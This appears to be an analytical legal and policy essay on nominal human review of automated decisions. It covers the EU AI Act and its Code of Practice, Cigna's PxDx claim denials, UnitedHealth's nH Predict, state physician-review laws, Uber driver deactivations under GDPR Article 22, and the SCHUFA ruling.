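The easiest violations to prove are organisational. An authority can see that a website identifies nobody as responsible, or ask for its review policy and find that it has none. It can also compare the staffing described in the policy with the amount published. Suppose a site publishes 400 AI-drafted articles a day and assigns two editors to review them, each working eight hours. Even without breaks, they have 2.4 minutes to read, fact-check and correct each article. The authority could reasonably conclude that many articles were published without substantive review, though it could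 not say which ones.

The best evidence that a particular article was not properly reviewed is often a mistake in it. A quotation from a report that does not exist would count against a publisher much as citing an invented case counts against a lawyer. A wrong vote count is less conclusive, because a careful editor can misread the minutes.

An authority can also ask for an explanation, as Judge Kang did with Webb. It could ask an editor which documents she compared with an article and what she changed. Her answers would be more convincing if the publishing system had kept earlier versions and the names of the accounts that edited them. The Code does not require a publisher to keep either. Without these records, an authority will find it very hard to show that AI altered an article after sign-off.

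The Guidelines and the Code are also in tension. According to the Guidelines, having an editorial policy is not enough on its own to qualify for the exemption. Under the Code, a signatory outside the media must have a policy, a description of its measures and staff, and a responsible person or body. The European Commission says that authorities will supervise signatories mainly by checking whether they have followed the Code. An inspector could therefore find a signatory's policy and staffing in order without examining any of its articles.

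Signing the Code does not conclusively prove compliance, so an authority that suspects nominal review can still investigate, but the Code gives it little help in doing so. The European Commission and the AI Board, which brings together the member states, have nevertheless confirmed that the Code is an adequate way to demonstrate compliance. About 190 organisations had signed it by the end of July 2026, including AI providers as well as publishers and other deployers.

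Organisations that do not sign the Code have to show by other means that they comply, for example by comparing their own measures with those in the Code, and they may receive more requests for information. A publisher that has not signed could therefore have to produce more evidence about its reviews than one that has. The lighter burden on signatories would be a reasonable reward if the Code required good evidence in advance, but for reviewed text it mainly requires a description of how review is supposed to work.

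Complaints could make up for some of the missing evidence, but the Code became weaker here too. Under the December draft, signatories would have provided a confidential channel for reporting missing labels. The final version only encourages them to offer one, and they have to review only reports made "in a substantiated manner". An ordinary reader can seldom substantiate a suspicion that nobody checked an article. A person misquoted in the article can at least show that the quotation is false, and an employee may know that the editors approve hundreds of drafts without opening them. Both can complain directly to the authority, because the Act gives that right to anyone with grounds to suspect a violation.

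## Health-insurance denials: doctors who sign in seconds

Many states require a company doctor to review a claim before a health insurer rejects it on medical grounds. Cigna, one of the largest health insurers in the United States, counted how many claims each of its doctors denied every month, and reporters obtained the counts in 2023. The doctors had spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each claim. Cigna kept these counts, whereas the EU's Code of Practice does not require a publisher to record who reviewed an article or when.

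### How PxDx produced denials

Cigna's system was called PxDx, short for "procedure to diagnosis". ProPublica's *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them* (2023), an investigation with The Capitol Forum, traces it to Alan Muney, a former paediatrician whom Cigna recruited in 2010 to look for savings. His team listed certain tests and procedures, along with the illnesses for which Cigna would accept each one. Software compared the diagnosis on each claim with the list. If the two did not match, it marked the claim for denial and sent it to a medical director, a doctor Cigna employed to review claims.

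Former employees said these doctors signed the denials in batches without seeing patient records. "We literally click and submit," one told the reporters, adding that 50 claims took about ten seconds.

A conventional denial, in which a nurse screened the claim and a doctor reviewed it, could cost a few hundred dollars, so Cigna had paid many cheap claims. PxDx made it worthwhile to refuse them. In 2014 Cigna considered adding a test for nerve damage to the list. It estimated that the change would lead it to reject more than 17,800 claims a year that it had previously paid, saving about $2.4 million, and it added the test.

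Nick van Terheyden, a doctor in Maryland, received a PxDx denial for a $350 blood test that had confirmed his vitamin D deficiency. When he appealed, a second Cigna doctor upheld the denial because his records showed no earlier deficiency, which he could hardly have documented without a test. An outside reviewer ruled in his favour seven months after the test. Cigna estimated that only 5 per cent of patients would appeal a PxDx denial.

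### From seconds to hours

Over two months in 2022, Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims through PxDx. At 1.2 seconds each, that comes to 100 hours of work for all the doctors together. If they had spent one minute on each claim, they would have needed 5,000 hours.

An internal spreadsheet listed the medical directors by name and the number of PxDx cases each had handled. Former Cigna doctors said these were all denials. Three of the directors handled about 264,000 cases in two months. The table's middle column of figures applies the 1.2-second average to each doctor. The last column instead assumes that each doctor worked 40 eight-hour days without a break and did nothing but PxDx cases.

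| Medical director | Denials in two months | Hours at 1.2 seconds each | Most time available per claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheryl Dopke | 121,000 | 40 | 9.5 seconds |
| Richard Capek | More than 80,000 | 27 | 14 seconds |
| Paul Rossi | More than 63,000 | 21 | 18 seconds |

The last column is the better evidence, because Cigna disputes the 1.2-second figure. Even if that figure is wrong, Dopke could not have given each claim ten seconds. But the calculation depends on the spreadsheet, and Cigna did not answer detailed questions about its numbers. None of the three doctors responded to the reporters.

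The average also does not show how the doctors worked. A doctor who signs 50 denials with one click has not divided that time among 50 patients, and may not have looked at any of their cases. Longer times would have been much weaker evidence for Cigna than short times are against it, because a doctor can leave a case open without reading it, like the clinic doctor who leaves a draft open for ninety seconds.

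### Simple software, and why it matters for AI

Cigna called the article "biased and incomplete". In a July statement, Cigna (2023) described PxDx as a way to pay doctors faster for a small number of relatively cheap procedures. *The Facts about Cigna Healthcare's Claims Review Process* adds that PxDx covered about 50 tests and treatments and that 94 per cent of the claims were paid automatically. It says that patients had already received the care, that their doctors could resubmit a claim with a corrected code, and that providers in Cigna's network were not supposed to bill patients for a denied service. It also says the process involved no "algorithms, artificial intelligence, or machine learning".

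PxDx was simple matching software, not AI. It compared one code with a list of others. It was still an algorithm in the ordinary sense of a fixed procedure for reaching a result, though Cigna (2025) also denied this in court.

There is a more serious dispute about what the doctors did. In the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), a filing that sets out both sides' positions, Cigna's lawyers said that medical directors reviewed the procedure, the diagnosis code, the coverage policy and other basic information before approving a denial. Muney had told ProPublica that no doctor or nurse reviewed these claims.

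Cigna's lawyers also argued that the doctors could work efficiently because the coverage policies already reflected the medical evidence. That is a reasonable defence of the list, but a doctor who only checks whether a code appears on it, which takes very little time, adds nothing to what the software has already done. A law that requires a doctor's judgement must require more than this check, such as noticing that a patient like van Terheyden needed the test even though his code did not match.

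The case is relevant to AI because the weakness was in the human review, which a better program would not have fixed. AI could make that review harder. A doctor can check a code against a published policy fairly quickly, but she can't check a prediction about one patient's recovery against a list. She would have to read the medical record, and a company that bought the software to save doctors' time has little reason to give her time to do that.

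### The lawsuit over PxDx

Patients sued Cigna in a California federal court in July 2023. Their health plans promised that a medical director would decide whether care was medically necessary. Cigna answered that medical directors did decide, since its doctors were the ones using PxDx to deny claims.

In *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants’ Motion to Dismiss* (2025), Judge Dale Drozd of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California rejected that reading. He held that letting an algorithm decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button" conflicted with the plan's plain language. He held that it also conflicted with a California statute that allows only a licensed physician, or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issues, to deny care as medically unnecessary. He wrote that at 1.2 seconds per request, the doctors allegedly could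 not even oversee the algorithm.

Drozd was ruling on whether the case could proceed, so he had to assume the patients' allegations were true. He has not found that the doctors failed to review anything. His reasoning still applies to any tool, because it depended on who made the decision, not on how the software worked.

The patients may now pursue claims that Cigna breached its duty to administer their plans faithfully and that it broke California's unfair competition law. Judge Drozd dismissed their claim for the unpaid benefits because they had not identified plan terms that entitled them to the particular services. A patient can therefore have a good argument that no doctor reviewed her case even if she has not shown that Cigna owed her money.

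Three of the six plaintiffs also lost the right to pursue the two surviving claims. A Cigna medical officer swore that every PxDx denial produced a separate letter and that those three had received none, and they had no evidence against this. Another plaintiff, Randall Rentsch, received a letter in 2016 that mentioned PxDx, but said he learned what the system did only from the 2023 article. By then he was too late for part of his case. Patients depend on the insurer to explain how it decided, and they can learn very little from the name of a program.

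By August 2026 Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages, and lawyers had questioned at least eight of its witnesses, according to the parties' *Joint Stipulation* (2026). The case shares witnesses with a similar lawsuit in Connecticut. On 30 October the patients asked Drozd to let them represent a class of 3 million people, as Hoff (2026) reported in *Cigna Patients Seek Hefty Class In Cigna Auto Denials Suit*. Under their proposed schedule, the parties would argue over that request until March 2027.

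### nH Predict and the names of the reviewers

The lawsuit against UnitedHealth, another large insurer, does concern AI. UnitedHealth's subsidiary naviHealth used a program called nH Predict, which estimates how long a patient will need care after leaving hospital. The families of two deceased patients sued in 2023, alleging that UnitedHealth relied on the program to cut off care under Medicare Advantage, the privately run version of the federal health programme for older people. Becker's *Judge orders UnitedHealth to hand over documents in AI coverage denial case* says they also allege that this overrode the judgement of patients' own doctors. UnitedHealth denies that nH Predict makes coverage decisions.

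In February 2025 Judge John Tunheim dismissed several claims because federal law displaced them, but he allowed the families to sue for breach of contract. UnitedHealth had promised in its documents that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make the decisions. The company asked to limit the first stage of evidence-gathering to whether nH Predict had replaced doctors in the named patients' cases. A magistrate judge refused in September 2025, according to Becker's *Judge denies UnitedHealth’s bid to limit discovery in AI coverage denial case*.

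In the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026), the same magistrate judge, Shannon Elkins, ordered UnitedHealth to give the names, telephone numbers and last known addresses of the medical directors and care coordinators who decided to end coverage for a sample of 300 members of the proposed class. UnitedHealth had named only the medical directors who reviewed the original plaintiffs' claims, and said that identifying everyone involved would mean naming thousands of people.

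UnitedHealth must also produce performance evaluations, pay documents and disciplinary records for the staff who made recommendations on this kind of care, going back to November 2017, before it began using nH Predict. The families' lawyers can use these to check whether the company rewarded staff for following the prediction or disciplined them for departing from it. The company must also turn over documents on the program's development, including whether its designers meant it to replace doctors' decisions, and on the work of its internal AI Review Board. Elkins did not order it to hand over the source code or the underlying data.

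That division is sensible. The contract promised that people would decide, so the useful evidence is about those people. The source code could show why nH Predict gave a patient 14 days of care, but not whether a doctor felt free to approve 20.

Elkins also cited a Senate investigation that found UnitedHealth's denial rate for care after a hospital stay more than doubled once it began using naviHealth and nH Predict. Doctors deferring to the program could explain the increase, but so could a stricter coverage policy. Only the individual files and the reviewers' testimony are likely to distinguish between these explanations.

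The case is not yet close to trial. In May 2026, the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota postponed the deadlines for expert evidence and class certification (*Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order*, 2026). In August, the parties were disputing whether UnitedHealth could add a new defence more than a year after the deadline, according to the *Plaintiffs’ Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants’ Motion* (2026).

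### What SB 1120 requires

California's Senate Bill 1120, the Physicians Make Decisions Act, took effect on 1 January 2025. It adds rules on software to the statute that Drozd applied to Cigna. The rules cover any "artificial intelligence, algorithm, or other software tool" that an insurer uses to review whether care is medically necessary, including in reviews after treatment. An insurer therefore can't avoid them by arguing that its system is too simple to count as AI.

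Under the Act, such a tool may not deny, delay or change care on grounds of medical necessity. A physician or another competent licensed professional must make that decision. The reviewer must consider the treating provider's recommendation, the patient's medical history "as applicable", and the patient's individual circumstances. The tool must also take account of individual clinical information and may not rely solely on group data.

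These requirements make nominal review easier to prove. If a doctor's screen shows only a list of codes, as former Cigna employees described, an inspector can show from the system's design that she did not consider the patient's circumstances, however long she spent. An insurer could use the words "as applicable" to argue that nobody needs a medical history to judge a routine blood test. Van Terheyden's appeal is good evidence against that argument, because both Cigna's second reviewer and the outside doctor based their decisions on his records.

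The Department of Managed Health Care, which regulates most Californian health plans, may inspect the tools and impose administrative penalties for each failure to comply. The state's insurance commissioner has similar powers over other health insurers. The Act sets no amount for these penalties. A wilful violation by a health plan is also a crime.

SB 1120 does not cover every patient whose claim a company doctor denies. State insurance laws generally don't apply to health plans that employers fund themselves, even if a company such as Cigna administers them, and federal law overrides most state rules for Medicare Advantage. But for insured employer plans, Drozd held that federal benefits law did not override California's older requirement that a licensed professional decide, because that requirement regulates insurance. The same reasoning should apply to SB 1120.

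### Names, signatures and time in other states

Other states followed in 2025. Arizona's House Bill 2175, in force since July 2026, comes closest to requiring a doctor's own judgement. A medical director must individually review each denial based on medical necessity, exercise independent medical judgement and not rely solely on recommendations from any other source. Signing denials in batches is very hard to reconcile with the requirement to review each one individually.

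Maryland's House Bill 820 resembles SB 1120, but adds a duty to report to the state whether software was involved in adverse decisions. Texas's Senate Bill 815 forbids reviewers to use an automated system to make an adverse decision "wholly or partly", and lets the insurance commissioner audit the use of such systems. Even under this seemingly strict wording, an insurer can argue that its software only recommended a denial and a doctor made it, which is roughly what Cigna argues about PxDx.

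| | Must the reviewer be named? | Must the reviewer sign? | Must anyone record the time spent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | Yes, in written denials to the treating provider, under an older rule | No | No |
| Arizona | Yes, through the signature | Yes, for refusals to approve care in advance, under an older rule | No |
| Maryland | Not under the 2025 law | Not under the 2025 law | No |
| Texas | Not under the 2025 law | Not under the 2025 law | No |

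Where a name or signature is required, the rule predates the concern about AI. It helps a patient or treating doctor know whom to ask, but it would not have exposed PxDx. Van Terheyden's letter carried Dopke's name, but he could not see that she had denied roughly 60,000 claims in one month.

A duty to record review times and the number of cases would have shown a regulator how quickly doctors were signing denials. Insurers could hardly call it burdensome, since Cigna already sent its medical directors a monthly scorecard of their PxDx cases. According to *A Doctor at Cigna Said Her Bosses Pressured Her to Review Patients’ Cases Too Quickly* (Rucker and Armstrong, 2024), the company also tracked every minute its doctors spent on coverage decisions. Cigna used these figures to manage its staff, and outsiders learned of them only through leaks and former employees.

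### The licence as a lever

Requiring a licensed reviewer ensures medical knowledge and also makes the reviewer easier to hold accountable. State boards keep public registers of doctors, so a doctor's name on a denial letter identifies one person, which a clerk's name or a user account might not. A doctor who loses her licence can't practise anywhere in that state, whereas an insurer can treat a fine as a cost of business. Lawyers face the same kind of threat from the State Bar.

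Before acting against a doctor for denying a claim, a medical board must accept that the denial is a medical act. A doctor who signs a letter calling a test "not medically necessary" has stated a medical opinion, though Cigna's doctors could cite the company's point that PxDx concerned payment, after the patient had received care. An Arizona appeals court treated a denial as a medical decision in *Murphy v. Board of Medical Examiners* (1997). John Murphy, an insurer's medical director, had refused to approve a gallbladder operation. The court held that the state's medical board could review his decision even though he was not treating the patient. The board had sent him only a letter of concern, which is a warning and not formal discipline.

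*Murphy* shows that a medical board can act, but the pressure on Cigna came from elsewhere. Maryland's insurance regulator told ProPublica that PxDx as described raised "some red flags", and ProPublica reported that a congressional committee asked Cigna for documents in May 2023. ProPublica's original article mentions no action by a medical board, but one may have investigated, since boards generally keep complaints confidential unless they bring charges. The California lawsuit names Cigna companies as defendants but none of the doctors who signed.

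Debby Day's experience suggests that disciplining doctors for careless reviews could prevent some wrong denials but might not stop managers from pressing them to work faster. Day, a medical director who worked at Cigna for nearly 15 years, told Rucker and Armstrong that she kept finding mistakes in files prepared by the company's nurses, such as the wrong name, body part or disease. In one file, a nurse had listed a mother as the patient instead of her newborn baby, who needed an epilepsy evaluation. Day corrected the file, which prevented an almost certain denial. She said her managers put her on a performance improvement plan and told her to work faster.

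If a doctor in Day's position faced a real risk to her licence, she would have a reason to refuse that her employer might respect, particularly if her colleagues faced the same risk. The risk would not change the scorecard or give her more time. A medical board can discipline the doctor who signs 60,000 denials in a month, but it generally has no power over the managers who set the pace, unless they are doctors too. Holding those managers accountable takes an insurance regulator or a lawsuit against the company.

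## Drivers dismissed by software: when human involvement is only symbolic

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) makes the company responsible for automated decisions. Article 22 protects people against decisions with legal or similarly serious consequences that a company bases "solely" on automated processing of their data. The law firm commentary *€825m Fine For Uber Shines Spotlight On Automated Decision Making* (Mills & Reeve, 2026) lists exceptions for contracts, legal obligations and consent. A company that relies on an exception must still protect the person's rights, usually including the right to contest the decision with a human.

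The word "solely" in Article 22 could let a company use the loophole that Green described, in which an employee clicks "confirm" before each dismissal and the company argues that the article never applied. Europe's data-protection authorities rejected that argument in guidelines they revised in 2018. Metikoš (2023), in *Leg het me nog één keer uit*, explains that under those guidelines human involvement must be more than symbolic and must come from someone with the authority and competence to change the decision. Zwenneblog (2022), a Dutch law blog, quotes another passage from the guidelines, under which a decision is not solely automated if the person making it also takes other factors into account.

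In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled on whether Uber had shown that kind of human involvement when it dismissed four drivers for alleged fraud.

### Four drivers and a review team in Kraków

*Drivers in Europe net big data rights win against Uber and Ola* (Lomas, 2023) describes the cases of four drivers, three in the UK and one in Portugal. Uber messaged each of them to say it had deactivated their account for fraud and that the decision was final. Only one of the four messages described the behaviour behind the accusation. The drivers argued that software had ended their contracts and cut off their income without meaningful human intervention, and that they had no chance to give their side.

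Uber said, as BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment* recounts, that software called ERAF used dozens of rules to look for signs of fraud and that two members of an operational risk team then examined the case. Uber's internal protocols required them to analyse facts beyond the software's information before they confirmed or ruled out fraud. De Clercq's *Amsterdam District Court rules on automated decision making Uber* adds that both employees had to agree before Uber could deactivate an account.

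In 2021 the Amsterdam District Court accepted this account and found meaningful human intervention, without testing whether the employees did what the protocols required. The drivers had not contested Uber's explanation, and Dutch civil procedure treats an uncontested statement as proven, according to EU Law Analysis (2021).

### Why the appeal court was not persuaded

On appeal, three of the four drivers won. The court held that Uber had not shown the employees' work to be "much more than a purely symbolic act". Uber had not explained how the employees influenced the decisions, and there was no evidence that anyone had contacted the three drivers before dismissing them. TaxiPoint reports that Uber had also not made the employees' qualifications clear. According to WageIndicator's *April 2023*, the court had no examples or figures for drivers the team had spoken to between a temporary block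 and the decision on whether to make it permanent.

The table sets Uber's description beside these gaps. The last column suggests records that could have filled them.

| Uber's description | What the court lacked | Records that could have helped |
|---|---|---|
| Two employees investigated each fraud signal | An explanation of how they influenced the decision | Each employee's notes and reasons |
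| The team was specialised and experienced | The reviewers' qualifications | Job descriptions and training records |
| The team could confirm or rule out fraud | Examples or numbers of cases that turned on a conversation with the driver | Files on flagged drivers whom the team cleared |

Uber lost because it could describe a procedure but could not show what anyone had done in these three drivers' cases. The court did not find that the employees in Kraków had approved the dismissals unread, and they may have spent an hour on each file. In the case against Cigna, by contrast, the company's own counts suggested that its doctors had spent only seconds on each claim.

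The fourth driver lost. Uber said someone had interviewed this driver in person before the deactivation, and the driver did not dispute it. The court considered that enough to make real human intervention plausible.

An interview is better evidence than a protocol because the driver knows whether it took place and can contradict the company. It is weaker evidence of how the interviewer used the answers, since the outcome may already have been settled. A company could respond to the judgment by calling every flagged driver for five minutes, but even a short call would have some value if it let a driver explain that an apparently unnecessary detour avoided a closed road.

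### The order to explain, and the daily penalty

The GDPR also entitles people to meaningful information about the logic of an automated decision. Uber had refused to give it, arguing that fraudsters and competitors could exploit the details. The court held that Uber had not justified a complete refusal. Uber had to disclose the factors it considered and their relative weight at an aggregate level, in enough detail for the drivers to understand why it had dismissed them.

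Six months later the District Court ruled that Uber had not complied in the cases of two drivers, one from the UK and one from Portugal. According to ADCU's *Uber ordered to pay €584,000 in penalties for failure to comply*, a statement by the drivers' union, Uber had supplied more information about its human review but none about the automated part of the decision. It also tried again to argue that the decisions had not been automated. The judge wrote that Uber might be deliberately withholding information to protect its business model. By then Uber owed the drivers €584,000 in penalties, plus €4,000 for each further day of delay, and the judge refused to cap the total. Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* (2023), an EU agency's record of the case, gives the same figures.

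These payments enforced the duty to explain the decisions, not the duty to have a person make them. But the appeal court limited this right to an explanation to fully automated decisions. If a company adds a reviewer who does enough to satisfy Article 22, it no longer owes the driver this explanation, even if the software's fraud score heavily influenced the outcome.

Metikoš criticises that limit and prefers the approach of Austria's data-protection authority, which in 2020 granted a request for information about a decision that was not fully automated. His view would help drivers, who need to know how the software works to judge whether a reviewer added anything. Computer Weekly's *Uber and Ola ordered to hand over more data to drivers* reports that drivers' organisations raised the same problem after the 2021 rulings, complaining that they had to prove automation before they could demand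 transparency.

### SCHUFA: when the score is already the decision

The Amsterdam judges looked for the decision in the final step, when employees approved the deactivation. In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice considered an earlier step in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency that calculates how likely people are to repay their debts. It held that an automatically calculated score can itself be an automated decision under Article 22 if another company relies heavily on it. Cash.Online's *Der teuerste Satz des Jahres lautet*, a German financial press commentary, warns firms that a final click on "confirm" may therefore not make a decision human.

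Suppose a credit agency gives a loan applicant a score of 31 out of 100, and a clerk at the bank rejects everyone who scores below 40. Under *SCHUFA*, the agency took the automated decision when its software calculated the score, and the clerk's later involvement doesn't change that. Otherwise, the bank could say that a human had decided, and the agency could say that it had only supplied a number.

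The judgment also changes which evidence is useful. A log showing that the clerk kept each file open for ten minutes would not help much if she still rejected everyone below 40. Evidence that she had studied applicants' payslips and approved a third of the low scorers would be much more useful, because it would show that the score did not decide the outcome. Cash.Online advises companies to examine closely any process in which people almost never correct the software's suggestion. Rare corrections are a sensible warning sign, but they don't prove that the review is nominal.

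It is less certain how far *SCHUFA* applies within a single company. The case concerned a score that one business calculated and another used, whereas Uber ran both the fraud software and the review team. A driver could argue that the fraud signal was the real decision if the two employees usually followed it. *SCHUFA*'s reasoning seems to apply equally well, because a person who loses their income is no better protected when the software and the reviewer belong to the same company.

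Regulators and courts have since continued to scrutinize credit scoring. PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* reports that in September 2025 Austria's data-protection authority ruled automated credit-scoring indicators unlawful under Article 22. Two months later, a German administrative court ordered SCHUFA to explain individual score calculations. In August 2026, a Berlin court upheld an order against a solar company that ran automated credit checks before visiting sites.

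### The fine for having no reviewer at all

Uber also received the largest Article 22 penalty discussed here. In August 2026 the Dutch data-protection authority fined two Uber companies €824,990,000 for automated deactivations between 2018 and 2022 and for telling drivers too little about them. The case began with complaints from 171 French drivers. Uber has appealed, and no court has made a final ruling, according to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*.

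The regulator found a "complete absence of human intervention", according to *Automated decisions* (2026) by CNIL, the French authority that worked with the Dutch one. The regulator therefore did not have to judge the quality of anyone's review. The finding covered temporary deactivations for suspected fraud, and both temporary and permanent ones for low customer ratings. It did not cover permanent deactivations for fraud, which the Amsterdam court had examined.

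Uber disputes part of this, telling Reuters that it had never automated permanent deactivations and that temporary suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief. Reuters' *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions* also reports Uber's objection that the fine was disproportionate because few drivers were affected, with 126 deactivated in Europe over low ratings in 2021. That figure covers only one year and excludes drivers the software suspended for suspected fraud.

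For enforcement, the timing of the review matters most. If software blocks a driver on Friday and an employee reinstates them on Monday, the driver has lost a weekend's income, however careful the employee was. The regulator's deputy chair, Monique Verdier, said a human being should have looked at such decisions first. Uber could argue that it must stop suspected fraudsters quickly, and some suspensions probably do prevent losses. But speed is a weak justification for automatically suspending drivers over low ratings, which accumulate over many trips.

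PPC Land calculates that the fine equals about 1.85 per cent of Uber's worldwide turnover in 2025, against a legal maximum of 4 per cent. The fine came about six years after the drivers' first complaint, and an appeal may reduce or overturn it.

Uber also faces a lawsuit over decisions far more frequent than dismissals. In Rechtspraak's *Stichting WIE International v Uber BV en Uber Technologies Inc*, a foundation argues that Uber violates Article 22 when its software sets a driver's pay for each trip and chooses who gets the trip. An employee could not easily consider each of those decisions before the passenger gives up waiting, so if the foundation wins, Uber will have to rely on one of the exceptions or change how the system works.

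### What regulators expect of a reviewer

The Dutch authority had started to define adequate review before it fined Uber. In a draft it published for consultation in March 2025, it argued that reviewers must have real authority to overrule an algorithm and must use that authority when the case calls for it. An employee with full power to reinstate drivers would still fail the second condition if she saw convincing evidence of a mistake and confirmed the dismissal anyway.

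The British regulator, the ICO, puts similar criteria into a form auditors can check. In *Human review*, part of its audit toolkit, the ICO expects organisations to give reviewers suitable training, a manageable caseload and enough independence to influence senior managers. Organisations should also log each time a reviewer overrides the AI, with the reasons. The ICO also expects a record of what reviewers considered when they made their final decision.

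Such records would have helped Uber in Amsterdam. A log of overrides could have supplied the missing examples of drivers whom the team had cleared, and notes on each file could have shown what the employees examined. The log alone would be less useful for judging the dismissals themselves, because it would not include the three drivers' cases. Notes on confirmed decisions are therefore just as important, although an employee who agrees with the software has less reason to write them carefully.

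Few employers seem close to this standard. The ICO spoke to more than 30 of them about software that screens job applicants and found that they often relied on it without effective human oversight, according to A&O Shearman's *ICO publishes guidance regarding regulatory expectations on the use of automated decision-making*.

### Meaningful involvement in British law

Britain's *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* requires anyone assessing whether a decision had "meaningful human involvement" to consider, among other things, how far it was the product of profiling, meaning automated evaluation of a person's characteristics or behaviour. This test is close to the one in *SCHUFA*, since both depend on how much the software's assessment influenced the result.

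Failing the test now has milder consequences in Britain than in the EU. A British company can generally take solely automated decisions if it provides the Act's safeguards. Mills & Reeve note that it may rely on its own "legitimate interests" to do so, which the EU rule does not allow. They add that this does not mean Uber's process would have been lawful in Britain. If Uber sent a London driver the same message today, saying that an unexplained dismissal was final, the message would be hard to reconcile with a right to contest the decision.

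A company in Britain therefore gains less by inventing a reviewer, because admitting that a decision was automated no longer means admitting a breach. It still gains something, because the safeguards do not apply to decisions with meaningful human involvement. The incentive is strongest for decisions that use sensitive data, such as information about health or ethnicity, because the Act still prohibits automating these, with narrow exceptions. A company without a real reviewer may therefore be unable to make such decisions.

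The Act sets a much lower standard for the intelligence services. Their decisions are not "entirely automated" if the process includes an opportunity for a human being to accept, reject or influence the decision. A process would apparently meet that standard even if the official who could have rejected a result never looked at it.

With Parliament's approval, ministers may also make regulations that declare what is or is not meaningful involvement in particular cases. This could help enforcement if they ruled out batch approvals, for example. But they could equally declare that a quick check is enough, and a court would then find it hard to rule that such a check was only symbolic.

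The ICO published its draft guidance on the new rules on 31 March 2026. The ICO says the draft explains how organisations can tell whether a decision is solely automated and what each safeguard involves. The previous guidance remains available until the ICO finalises the new version. The draft indicates how the regulator reads the Act, but courts may interpret "meaningful" differently.

### The EU proposal to loosen Article 22

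The European Commission proposed its own change to Article 22 in November 2025, as part of the Digital Omnibus package of amendments. According to PPC Land, the proposal would turn the article from an individual right into a list of conditions under which automated decisions are allowed. It would also state that a company may decide by automation alone even if a human could have made the decision. This second change would matter most for the contract exception, because a driver could no longer argue that automation was unnecessary simply because an employee was available.

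EDRi (2026), a network of European digital-rights groups, objected that the proposal moved away from a prohibition with limited exceptions. Member states began negotiating the package in the Council of the EU's *Presidency compromise text on Omnibus VII* (2026), dated 20 February. EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus* reports that a draft of their first compromise dropped the change to Article 22. In April the Council circulated an explanatory note on a second compromise text.

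The Council's drafts are not law, and the European Parliament must also agree to any amendment. In November 2026 Mills & Reeve still described Article 22 as a right with three exceptions. If the Commission's version were adopted after all, companies would have less need for a nominal reviewer, much as in Britain, but drivers would lose a ground for demanding that a person make the initial decision.

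### Who has to prove what

The Uber judgments show how much depends on the burden of proof. Under the ordinary rule in Dutch law, whoever relies on a fact must prove it, so a driver would have to prove that no one seriously reviewed the case (Zwenneblog, 2023). But the GDPR requires the company that controls the data to be able to demonstrate that it has complied. Zwenneblog leaves open whether this partly reverses the burden.

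There is a strong argument for reversing the burden of proof, because a driver in London cannot find out what two employees in Kraków read before they closed his account, while Uber can ask them. Uber could object that proving meaningful review for every decision years later would be expensive, and that some former drivers would sue in the hope that the records had gone. Limiting how long companies must keep records would be a better answer to those concerns than making the driver prove something he cannot see.

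The appeal court came close to reversing the burden of proof without saying so. It expected Uber to give a concrete account of the human involvement and ruled against the company when it gave none. A driver must still dispute the company's account first. In 2021 the drivers left Uber's description of its team unchallenged and lost, and in 2023 the fourth driver's claim failed because the interview was undisputed. A driver who receives a polished account of the review process should therefore specifically deny that the review happened in his case and ask who carried it out.

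The GDPR does not make that person answerable. The fine is against Uber B.V. and Uber Technologies Inc., and Uber was liable for the daily penalties. The published accounts of the Amsterdam case identify the reviewers only as members of a team. Holding the company liable is fairer than punishing two employees for following a protocol they did not write, and it gives the company a reason to change the protocol. But a manager who set an impossible quota can also remain anonymous unless the company traces the failure itself.

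Identifying the reviewers would still have been useful as evidence. Uber could have asked the two employees to tell the court what they had checked and why they had rejected an innocent explanation. If each had signed the decision, the drivers' lawyers would have known whom to question, though the signatures would not have proved that the employees did the work. Article 22 did not require Uber to appoint particular reviewers in advance, whereas the EU AI Act requires deployers of high-risk systems to assign oversight to competent people.

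## High-risk systems in the EU: assigning competent overseers

Uber's fraud software would probably be a high-risk system if the company launched it under the full rules of the EU AI Act, because the Act's list of high-risk uses includes decisions to end a work relationship. Uber both built and used the software, so it would have the provider's duty to make oversight possible and the deployer's duty to assign people to carry it out.

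### What the provider must build

Article 14 requires the provider to make oversight possible by building safeguards into the system, specifying measures for the deployer to carry out, or both. The European Commission's *Article 14*, the official consolidated text, lists five abilities that the system must give its overseers "as appropriate and proportionate". The right-hand column applies them to a tool that ranks job applicants.

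| The overseer must be able to | Example |
|---|---|
| Understand the system's capacities and limits, and monitor it for anomalies | A recruiter knows that the tool often misreads foreign certificates |
| Remain aware of automation bias | She knows that she may trust the ranking too readily |
| Interpret the output correctly | She knows what a score of 62 measures |
| Decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output | She can invite an applicant whom the tool ranked last |
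| Intervene in the system or stop it safely | She can halt a batch of automatic rejections |

An inspector can check some of these requirements by trying the product. If a recruiter cannot use it to invite a low-ranked applicant, the provider is at fault, however diligent the recruiter is.

### What the deployer must do

The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers to follow the provider's instructions and to assign oversight to people who have competence, training, authority and "the necessary support". It does not mention time, but a regulator could reasonably treat time as part of support, because a well-trained recruiter with full authority still can't oversee a ranking if her manager gives her 600 applications a day.

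The deployer must also keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months, according to *Article 26*, a summary by the software consultancy INNOQ. The European Commission's *Article 12* requires a high-risk system to be able to record events so that others can trace how it functioned. This general duty does not expressly require the log to name a reviewer. A log could therefore show that the tool gave an applicant 31 points at 10.04 without showing who, if anyone, read her application.

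### Two people for a face match

The Act is much stricter about remote biometric identification, in which software identifies people at a distance, for example by comparing faces on camera with a database. Under Article 14(5), the deployer may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. *EU AI Act human oversight*, an online guide, says this is the only place where the Act sets a number of reviewers, and that having a second person merely countersign the first one's decision does not satisfy the rule.

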